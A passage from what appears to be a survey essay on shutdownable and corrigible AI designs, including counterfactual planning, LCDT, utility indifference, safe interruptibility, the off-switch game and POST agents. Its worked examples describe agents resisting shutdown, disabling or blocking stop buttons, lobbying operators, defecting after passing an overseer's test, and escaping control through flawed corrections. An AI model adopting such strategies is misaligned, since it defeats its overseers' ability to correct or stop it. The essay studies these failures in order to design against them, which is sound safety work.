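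The oracle learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand training examples take 100,000 questions. The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful for training only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. And people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world influenced by the second oracle's answer.

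### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that separates learning from planning. The agent learns as accurate a model of its surroundings as it can. At each time step, its program uses that model to build a "planning world" that differs from reality in a way the designer chose. The agent finds the best policy for the planning world and takes that policy's next action in the real world.

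One simple edit ends the planning world after a fixed number of steps, which gives the agent a short horizon. Another lets people in the planning world press the stop button without stopping the agent, though the button still works in the real world. In the planning world, the ten-day agent expects 10 from complying and 9 from disabling the button, so it complies.

Holtman adds two automatic stops that are also missing from the planning world. One triggers after a set time. The other triggers when the agent's expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit, because a sudden jump could mean that the agent has become dangerously powerful.

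Evidence cannot correct these false beliefs the way it corrects a dogmatic prior, because the agent never learned them. The program reapplies the same edit at every step. Even if the agent had an accurate model of how its own program stops, the planner would not use it.

Holtman distinguishes the planning-world agent, which maximises reward but never meets a working button, from the real agent, which only carries out the chosen action. He argues that people confuse the two when they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to realise that the button reduces its reward and remove it. This is a good argument for a program built to his specification, but it wouldn't apply to a trained system that had come to pursue reward in the real world.

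The split leaves the agent's predictions intact but can still lead to bad plans. Suppose a robot's operators will stop it at noon. At 11:55 it may begin draining a chemical tank that is dangerous when half empty, because it plans as if it had all afternoon to finish. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing, which would help here if the designers had foreseen the problem with the tank.

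The agent may also have a reason to control the button because the button affects how people behave. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips by threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in the planning world behave like real people, so they may reach for the button instead of giving in. Blocking the button makes the threat more effective, even though pressing it does nothing to the agent in that world. If the agent could reach the button first, its best plan may be to block it and then make the threat, but it has no reason to try if people would always get there first.

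Holtman also moves the counterfactual oracle's erasure of answers into the planning world, so that no real answers have to be erased. The learned model must then predict what happens when nobody reads an answer, though it may have learned from few or no such cases.

### Assuming no influence on other agents

Even with the button removed, the agent can still plan around people's reactions in other ways. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a broader edit. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. Under LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, the agent also assumes that its action has no effect on the decisions of other agents or its future self.

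The agent starts with an ordinary causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It cuts the last arrow on every path from its present choice to someone's decision. It then predicts that decision from a fixed prior about what it would do, rather than from the action it is considering. The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can still learn how people really respond.

One example in the essay concerns an agent that cannot tell whether an overseer is testing it. The agent faces a test and then, if it cooperates, a real case. Defecting in the test earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting in the real case earns 4. An agent that always defects earns 1, but one that defects with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes passes the test and then defects in the real case. An LCDT agent assumes that its choice cannot affect the overseer, so it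 sees no value in passing the test. It therefore always defects, and the overseer catches it in the test.

The assumption also makes the agent much less useful. It will not ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to change nothing. If a person decides its reward, as in approval-directed training, the agent is indifferent between all its actions. The essay suggests using LCDT for imitation, because that task doesn't require the agent to influence anyone. The agent only predicts what a person, or a simulated group of people consulting one another, would do.

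LCDT also needs a model that marks which of its parts are agents. If the model represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of them marked as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links to that person, and the agent may deceive them just as it might without LCDT.

A commenter on the essay raised the case of a person flying a kite. If an LCDT agent burns the kite, it must still expect the person to move the kite left or right as often as before. The agent could then be 99% sure the kite no longer exists and 80% sure the person is flying it. Holtman, who joined the discussion, pictured the person miming with an invisible kite. He thought the model would still give every action a score, though perhaps a strange one.

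A defender of LCDT accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a choice and does not affect how the agent learns. But the agent affects the world through its choices. The commenter pointed out that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future decisions will be the same either way.

The same commenter described an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons before a person presses one. The swap changes what each button does but doesn't influence which one the person presses, so LCDT allows it. The commenter granted that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so designers could often notice and correct such behaviour in training, but any swaps they didn't notice would remain.

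This objection applies directly to an off switch, because the design's safety depends on how someone chose to model shutdown. Suppose the ten-day agent's model treats the switch as part of its surroundings. LCDT makes the agent assume that it can't change the operators' decision to press the switch, but it can still cut the wire, so disabling the switch is worth 9 and complying is worth 5.5. If the model treats shutdown as a change in the agent's own later decisions, LCDT removes that link and the agent gains nothing by tampering.

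### Suspecting a simulation

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system might behave well because it suspects it is in a simulation and wants its simulators to reward it. He called this "anthropic capture". The agent has to be unsure enough about whether it is in a simulation, but nobody has to edit its plans.

Suppose the ten-day agent assigns probability *q* to being in a simulation whose makers will end all reward if it touches the switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 9(1 − q), so the agent complies if *q* is above about 39%. If it instead expects the simulators to impose a penalty of 100, a *q* of just over 3% is enough.

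Some AI researchers have suggested making a system doubt that its world is real by training it in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating the process. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a highly capable system would recognise the real world because it is large enough to explain how the system came to exist and contains far more computing power than the system needs. For example, if the system made a brilliant stock trade, a billion human trades might follow within a day, which its operators could hardly fake.

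The supplement also cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach as a result. This shows that a model can recognise some tests. The proposal needs the model to mistake real use for a test, rather than a test for real use, but a model that can tell the two apart is harder to fool about either.

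No observation can exclude a perfect simulation, so the agent might keep some doubt. The supplement's stronger objection is that the agent would have no particular reason to think its simulators care about people. If it thinks a penalty of 100 is equally likely for complying and for tampering, the two threats cancel out, and it goes back to comparing 5.5 with 9. The designers would have to give it a belief about what the simulators want as well as a belief that they exist.

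### Simulators that nobody chose

An agent might come to believe in simulators even if nobody intended it. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, the starting point for AIXI and for many idealised predictors, may be "malign". Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that this prior includes every program that could produce the data, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

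Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the world that contains the predictor Predictoria. The space of possible programs may contain another simple universe, Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence Predictoria. They simulate it from the point of view of its important decision-makers. Each simulation matches the real observations up to an important moment and then departs from them. If the predictor assigns some probability to being inside such a simulation, its forecasts will reflect what the Adversarians have chosen to show it.

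The argument depends on this explanation being short. A program that describes the real universe must also specify which observations to output, and these could come from anywhere, even inside a star or a cloud of dust. The Adversarians simulate only decision-makers, so a program that runs their universe may need fewer bits to pick out the right observations. Suppose the two universes have the same physical laws, and the remaining details take 150 bits for the real one and 140 for Adversaria. The agent then starts out giving the simulation 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight as the truth.

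*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use where this could matter. People give a predictor a stream of data and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A hypothesis that predicted all the earlier data correctly could then output whatever text its simulators preferred, and people would act on it.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because he thought that if sound reasoning led to taking the simulators seriously, people should take them seriously too. He changed his mind because the universal prior assigns low probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Data from a robot would therefore be improbable under this prior, and receiving such data could shift weight to strange explanations.

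He still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and care about other universes. The Adversaria hypothesis would also lose weight whenever an expected intervention did not happen. Wei Dai, who raised a related objection to BoMAI, suggested that the simulators could keep starting new simulations that match everything observed so far, so that the simulations' combined weight would not fall.

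One reader proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs, which would make the predictor computable while keeping a limit on its total error. Another replied that a limit on total error still allows a hypothesis with goals to wait any length of time before making one harmful false prediction. It could also, without penalty, make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take, and these would amount to a dogmatic prior that no designer had chosen.

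This is a problem for designs that keep an accurate model for learning and edit it for planning. Holtman's edit removes the stop button's effect but doesn't check the rest of the model for hypotheses with aims of their own. No one can run the universal prior exactly, and Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations. The argument does show that good past predictions don't guarantee that a model is accurate about the choices that matter.

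### Predictors with no stake in their answers

A predictor does not need a false belief to be harmless if it has no goal that its answers could serve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and the design aims to leave out the goals and greatly limit the means.

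*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for its central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The Predictor's training is "consequence-invariant", meaning nobody rewards or selects a version for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new version, but may not choose between versions by comparing their results in the world.

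The data also separate facts from what people have said. If an author wrote that a drug works, the data record that the author wrote it, and whether the drug works is a separate question. This is meant to let the Predictor explain human goals and deceptions without imitating them. Bengio and colleagues describe what this conversion of the data must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can account for how readers respond to a forecast. For the invented company, it could report a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, 7.8 if someone publishes 6, and 10.5 if someone publishes 10.5. Some questions have several forecasts that would come true if published. For example, if predicting that a bank will fail would start a run on it, and predicting that it will survive would calm its customers, either forecast could be accurate. Bengio and colleagues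 leave the choice between such forecasts to a separate program, the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

A guardrail also uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail:

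P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

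They argue that R is small because serious harm would need many false predictions that fit together, and few random Predictors would make them. They argue that C is small because training doesn't reward causing the harm. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem proves neither. It also excludes harms that one honest mistake could cause.

The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same prior and data. If a malign hypothesis had distorted those probabilities, an honest Predictor would reproduce the distortion. Bengio and colleagues set Christiano's problem aside, without solving it, by assuming that the prior and data are neutral and that the ideal reasoner's answers would be safe behind the guardrail.

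They also leave out the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a program that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper recommends adding independent verification and operational controls. If such a program planned for the ten-day agent's reward, it could query the Predictor about disabling the switch. An honest Predictor would forecast a value of 9 for disabling it, against 5.5 for complying. The Predictor would gain nothing from this forecast, but the program would have a reason to disable the switch unless the guardrail counted doing so as a harm.

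## Making an agent indifferent to being shut down or changed

Designers can leave an agent's forecasts accurate and give it extra utility to offset whatever it would lose by being shut down. Its total utility is then the same whether or not its operators shut it down. Researchers call this method utility indifference.

### Paying the agent what it would lose

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI system rigged with explosives and watched by a guard with a finger on the detonator. If the system decided to turn against people, it would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, its easiest plan would leave the explosives alone, because every extra step adds a chance of failure. The guard could then still destroy it.

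To set those two values equal by hand, people would have to understand the system's goal, and they need the guard because they don't. Armstrong's formula uses the system's own utility function, *u*, instead. It groups possible worlds by their history up to an event X, such as a shutdown. Within each group, U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds in which X happens, and U(E₀) is the average for those in which it doesn't. The new utility function, *v*, changes only the worlds in which X happens:

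v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

If the ten-day agent works on day 1, it ends with a total of 10 when it keeps running and 1 when its operators shut it down. The formula adds 10 − 1 = 9 to the lower total, the same amount that earlier removed the agent's reason to disable the switch.

The payment has to be exact. The earlier payment of 12 made it worth losing a day's work to provoke a shutdown, and an agent that lost no work would gain even more, 13 against 11.5. The right amount also changes over time. After four days the agent has only six days of reward left to lose. If it then won a contract that doubled its daily reward, it would have 12 to lose. A fixed payment of 9 would give it a reason to seek shutdown before the contract and to avoid it afterwards.

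Armstrong recommended tying the event to something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant. If the agent became certain that X would happen, calculating U(E₀) would mean averaging over impossible worlds, and so dividing zero by zero. He also warned that a self-improving agent might keep the formula and still defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of misbehaving in worlds where the event never occurs.

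### The correction term

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a small model of a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. In the model, the agent takes an action *a*₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action, *a*₂. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, describes the agent's task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down safely. The agent maximises

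U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if someone does

The correction term *f* makes the two cases equally good in expectation:

f(a₁) = 𝔼[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − 𝔼[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Suppose U_S gives the ten-day agent 5 for stopping and 0 for carrying on. If the agent complies on day 1, it expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, so *f* is 10 − 5 = 5. If the button is pressed, the agent gets 5 + 5 = 10 for stopping and 0 + 5 = 5 for carrying on, so it stops. The correction *f* doesn't depend on *a*₂, so it can't distort this choice.

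Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to influence its programmers. Penalties for manipulation seemed less promising to them because a penalised agent would still gain by influencing its programmers in some way that the penalty didn't cover, so it would have a reason to look for one.

They also proved that a badly chosen reward for shutdown causes problems whether it is too small or too large. Too large may be more dangerous, because an agent that wants its button pressed but can't reach it might do harm to get someone to press it. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) nevertheless defends giving an agent shutdown as its goal, and calls this problem "not so serious". The argument is that an agent that can reach its own button would press it, and one that found a way to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone. This reply is much weaker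 for an agent that can't reach the button.

### What the correction fails to protect

Soares and colleagues wanted their agent to stop when someone presses the button, without causing or preventing the press. They also wanted it to build only successors and subsystems that obey the button, and otherwise to do its normal task. They showed that the correction term doesn't meet all of these requirements.

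Their first counterexample is an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work. With invented numbers, the comparison might be:

| Machines | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
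| Ignore the button | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the button. However bad the result is according to U_S, the correction cancels the whole loss, so the agent won't give up even 0.1 units of utility to avoid that result. For the same reason, it has no motive to repair a broken button or to keep the shutdown code when it rewrites itself.

In the second counterexample, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises 𝔼[U_N | not pressed] to 10. The correction term raises the expected total after a press to 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 5 more to the agent than just watching, although the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

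An agent that couldn't build an arm might commit itself to causing damage whenever things went badly, because its programmers would then press the button. If the programmers were likely to press it after news the agent considered good, the agent would have an incentive to change them. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault. The agent would then consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, rather than what tends to happen in cases where nobody presses it.

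Both counterexamples arise because the agent chooses its first action as a normal agent would if it were sure nobody would press the button. The same distortion led the ten-day agent in an earlier example to prefer a slow project it had only a 50% chance of finishing.

The programmers must also write U_S before they know what the agent will be doing when they press the button. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could injure people nearby, but dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

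### Separating the aims of indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three goals that designers may have for an agent. The first is to make its rewards depend on an event without giving it a motive to change the event's probability. The second is "effective disbelief", where the agent behaves as if the event could never happen. The third is to move the agent from one reward function to another while it acts as if it didn't expect the change.

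Effective disbelief is useful in the counterfactual oracle, which works by answering as if nobody will read the answer. It is less suitable for an agent that runs machinery, because that agent should prepare for a shutdown.

### Learners that operators can interrupt

The correction term applies to an agent that plans with a known utility function. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied agents that learn from reward while people occasionally interrupt them. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and an operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions cut the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

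"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in a robot's own policy, not as an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, the robot follows a prepared interruption policy, such as walking back inside. An agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns, despite many interruptions, approaches what would be best if it were never interrupted.

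Whether a learning algorithm qualifies depends on how it values the next situation. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q, of the total reward that follows each action. After each step they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q among the next actions

Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the next action actually taken

Suppose a robot steps outside and gets no immediate reward. The best action it could take next has an estimated value of 10, but an operator forces it to stop, which has an estimated value of 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 9, because it uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa's target is 0, because it uses the value of the action actually taken. Sarsa so learns to avoid places where people interrupt it, while Q-learning doesn't count the interruption against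 going there. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and report that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

An agent that correctly plans around its interruptions is not indifferent to them. In another example, the best plan without interruptions passes through a state where operators may interrupt the agent. That plan is worth 2, but less than 1.75 if interruptions come at least half the time. A plan that avoids the state is worth 1.8, so an agent that accounts for interruptions this frequent chooses it.

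The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If operators always interrupted it at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn about the actions available there. The probability that a button press takes effect must therefore start below 1 and rise towards it. Early in training, the agent would sometimes ignore the button, which is awkward for a safety device. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown and a permanently broken button.

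Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. Because the agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again, it has no reason to resist shutdown or to maintain the button.

### A factory that lobbies its customers

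Before designing his agent that plans in an edited world, Holtman tried to give an indifferent agent a reason to keep its shutdown mechanism in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020). He simulated an all-knowing agent running a car factory. Each step, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after step 6, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

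Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When each act of lobbying could postpone the press by two steps, the people never pressed the button during the 25-step run. Holtman could stop the lobbying by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

His correction calculates the balance at the moment of the press:

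f = V(normal reward) − V(shutdown reward)

Each V is the total reward that an agent with that reward function could expect from then on. With this term, the agent stopped lobbying no matter how effective lobbying was.

The 2015 correction is calculated from the agent's last action before the button press, using cases in which nobody presses the button. But an all-knowing agent can be certain that someone will press it, so it has to average over cases with zero probability. This requires dividing by zero, as Armstrong had warned. When Holtman simulated the correction with the undefined value set to zero, the agent went back to lobbying.

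Holtman also tested a version of the coin toss in which the agent could double its output for one step or lose it all, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled even at a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused at 40% and accepted at 60%, as it would for a bet on cars alone. It would still build the arm, because it was indifferent to whether the arm pressed the button.

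### Giving it a reason to keep the button

In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, so the agent can change or lose it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had worked out when such an agent leaves its goal unchanged. It must foresee how a change to itself would affect its later actions and judge those actions by its present utility function. A chess program that judged the future by whatever function it would have by then could replace its goal with one that always returns 1.

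Holtman's agent meets both conditions, and this protects its shutdown instructions. Suppose that after the shutdown button is pressed, the normal reward would be worth 10 and the shutdown reward 5. An agent with intact instructions gets the shutdown reward plus a correction for the difference, or 5 + (10 − 5) = 10. If the agent had altered its instructions, its successor might earn only 3 by the original shutdown reward. The correction would still subtract the 5 that an intact agent would have earned, so the total would fall to 3 + (10 − 5) = 8.

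The agent also gets a refund when it loses equipment. If electric production breaks down, even an intact agent would earn less after the press, and the correction makes up the difference. In one simulation, the agent could have prevented such a breakdown by building one fewer car, but it didn't. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which a shutdown-reward agent could expect less than 5. With the penalty, the agent protected the equipment. It also built a second petrol line that it could stop, whereas before it had been indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one.

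The penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. An unstoppable production line that makes petrol engines but no complete cars doesn't trigger it. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subsystems they can redirect, because their own plans may change. This is plausible, but it concerns the agent's control over its subsystems, not the operators' control.

He proves that the agent acts exactly like a normal agent before the press, apart from the penalty, and exactly like a shutdown-reward agent afterwards. The proof assumes that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. In a simulation that broke this assumption, a visitor offered free petrol cars if the agent would delete its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused until the offer reached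 5,006 cars. Such a large penalty is also dangerous, because the agent might spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or pay anyone who made even an unconvincing threat to alter its function.

Holtman found a stranger loophole when he couldn't finish the proof without assuming that the world responds the same way whichever reward function the agent has. If that is false, the agent can build a device that sabotages electric production only when it detects an agent with nothing but the shutdown reward function. Such an agent exists only in the calculation of *f*, so the device does no real damage. But the device lowers the amount that *f* subtracts, so the agent gains from a button press, and it lobbied for an earlier press. A revised correction removes this loophole by keeping the agent's actual reward function in place during the hypothetical calculation.

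An indifferent agent may still tamper with the button for other reasons. The agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so raised car production by 1% for one step, but left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Holtman proposes making tampering harder. For example, operators could regularly send the agent a signed permission to continue, so that it would have to break the encryption or steal the key to keep running without their permission.

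The corrected agent still plans as if nobody will press the button, even when it knows the exact step at which someone will. In one run, it stopped production to build a better petrol line just before someone pressed the button, and it never used the new line.

### The designs against the three requirements

The table below shows how well each design meets the three requirements that Taylor and colleagues set in 2016. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise requires the agent to want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself.

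| Design | No incentive to cause or prevent the change | Incentive to preserve the mechanism | Reasonable beliefs about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Only while the amount is right | No | Yes |
| Correction term of Soares and colleagues | No, as the coin toss shows | No | No, it acts as if pressing after bad luck prevents the bad luck |
| Safely interruptible Q-learning | Yes, once it has learned enough | No | It has no model of the mechanism |
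| Holtman's agent | Yes, if tampering is expensive enough | Yes, but a large enough bribe outweighs it | Yes, but it plans as if nobody will press |

Holtman's agent comes closest. Its beliefs may or may not count as reasonable, depending on whether one looks at its predictions or its plans. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy every condition in his proof and still have other reasons to lobby.

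### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

An agent that doesn't know exactly what its operators want may have its own reason to leave them in control. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the plan's value to that person, who knows this value better than the robot does.

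Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The working switch is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the robot, which would give up as much as that to repair it. An indifferent agent would give up nothing to repair the switch unless its designers had added a separate incentive like Holtman's.

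If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only while *e* is below 40%. With these payoffs, the robot defers when her chance of error is smaller than its own chance of being wrong about the plan. If it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, she has to be right more than 99% of the time for it to defer. If it is completely sure, waiting can never be better than acting.

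Tong's warehouse robot has a similar threshold. Asking the operator becomes worthwhile when the chance that the operator minds the hazard reaches about 12%. If the robot wrongly put that chance at 5%, it would topple the stack without asking.

The objection that a confidently wrong agent regains the old incentives matters in practice. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing that they are unhappy. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it is certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't prevent this because the programmers left open only how to satisfy people, and their mistake was in the goal itself.

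The correction term works even without such doubts. An agent certain of a wrong goal still stops when someone presses the button, because the term adds as much utility as the agent believes it loses by stopping. Holtman therefore suggests adding his correction to agents that learn their goals from people, as an emergency stop in case the learning goes wrong. Until someone used the emergency stop, such an agent could still gain by manipulating people into teaching it a goal that was easier to satisfy.

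## Goals that gain nothing from a longer life or more resources

Compensating an agent for shutdown works only if the amount is exactly right. Designers could avoid having to set this amount by giving the agent a goal that a longer life or more resources would not help it achieve.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) traces the need for balance to the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long life makes it prefer that one, so it may resist shutdown. Any small improvement to the short life may make it seek shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that small improvements to either life don't make them prefer it.

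People seem to have such preferences about ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always pick mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of utility can produce these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavors, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

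Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent. The condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
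2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

An agent of this kind prefers a ten-day life that earns 10 to a ten-day life that earns 9. It has no preference between a ten-day life and a one-day life, however much each earns.

Thornley intends POST as a backstop for cases where training has failed to produce good goals, so the agent's preferences between lives of the same length can be bad, such as a preference for more paperclips. He expects POST to be easier to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because the length of a life is much easier to measure than resistance. What counts as resistance depends on what people want, since an agent may keep itself running by satisfying its user but not by manipulating them.

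### Refusing to pay for more time

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between lives of different lengths need not resist shutdown about half the time, because agents in the real world choose between gambles, not between lives of known length. A competent agent gives every length a probability above zero, since no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting shutdown and allowing it therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities.

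Thornley then adds a condition called "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". It requires that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot doesn't mind which of two identical cups it gets. Bribing the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely would waste its user's money, and ordinary training would discourage that. Thornley applies the condition to lives of different lengths and calls the result Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

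In the ten-day example, suppose disabling the switch works 99% of the time. Either choice can then lead to a life of one day or ten:

| Length of life | Reward if it complies | Reward if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 0 |
| Ten days | 10 | 9 |

Complying is better at both lengths, so the agent complies. An ordinary agent would disable the switch, because its expected reward is 5.5 for complying and 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 for disabling. The 1% chance of failure matters because if the first agent were certain that disabling would work, the two choices would no longer share all their possible lengths, and it would pick between them at random.

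Comparing two options separately under each possible outcome can be a mistake when the choice affects which outcome occurs. Thornley discusses a driver who can pay $10 to stop someone smashing his windscreen. Whether the windscreen ends up smashed or intact, the driver would rather have kept the $10, but he should still pay because paying makes an intact windscreen more likely. Thornley answers that a POST agent's case is different. The driver prefers paying $10 and having an intact windscreen to paying nothing and having a smashed one, while a POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one.

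The agent can still make investments. Suppose one plan earns $1 today, and another earns nothing today but $3 tomorrow if the agent is still running. The second plan is worse in a one-day life and better in a two-day life, so Neutrality doesn't determine which plan the agent chooses. A stronger version, Neutrality+, has the agent add up each plan's utilities across the possible lifespans without weighting them by probability. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for the first plan and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

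Such an agent acts as if nothing could change its chance of shutdown, though it may know otherwise. Its designers set the weight of each length during training, which makes its plans less responsive to new information. In the earlier choice between steady work and a slow project, equal weights give 1 + 10 = 11 for steady work and 0 + 10.8 = 10.8 for the project. The agent would stick to steady work even if it learned that the chance of shutdown had fallen to 1%, when the expected reward would be 10.69 for the project and 9.91 for steady work.

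### When resisting is better at some length

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting has some downside for the agent. Thornley imagines a paperclip-making agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. The agent has no interest in the button, but the factory stops anyone from pressing it. Putting several shutdown buttons in different places would make this kind of accident unlikely.

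The case is harder when the agent learns something about itself by surviving. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one. Resisting yields 0 in a short life but 10 in a long one, because an agent that resists and survives learns that it is powerful. Resisting is better at one length and worse at the other, and if both lengths get equal weight, it wins by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of a longer life from 10% to 10.01%. The reply is reassuring only if feeble attempts fail, and a very capable agent may be able to avoid shutdown with little effort.

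### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training doesn't produce random choices, because when an agent can see everything relevant, some fixed choice is always at least as good. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that favours variety. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent goes through the same task many times in a row without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. In run *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

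λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The term *m* is the largest total the agent could collect in a life of that length, so dividing by *m* stops the agent from getting more reward for a longer life.

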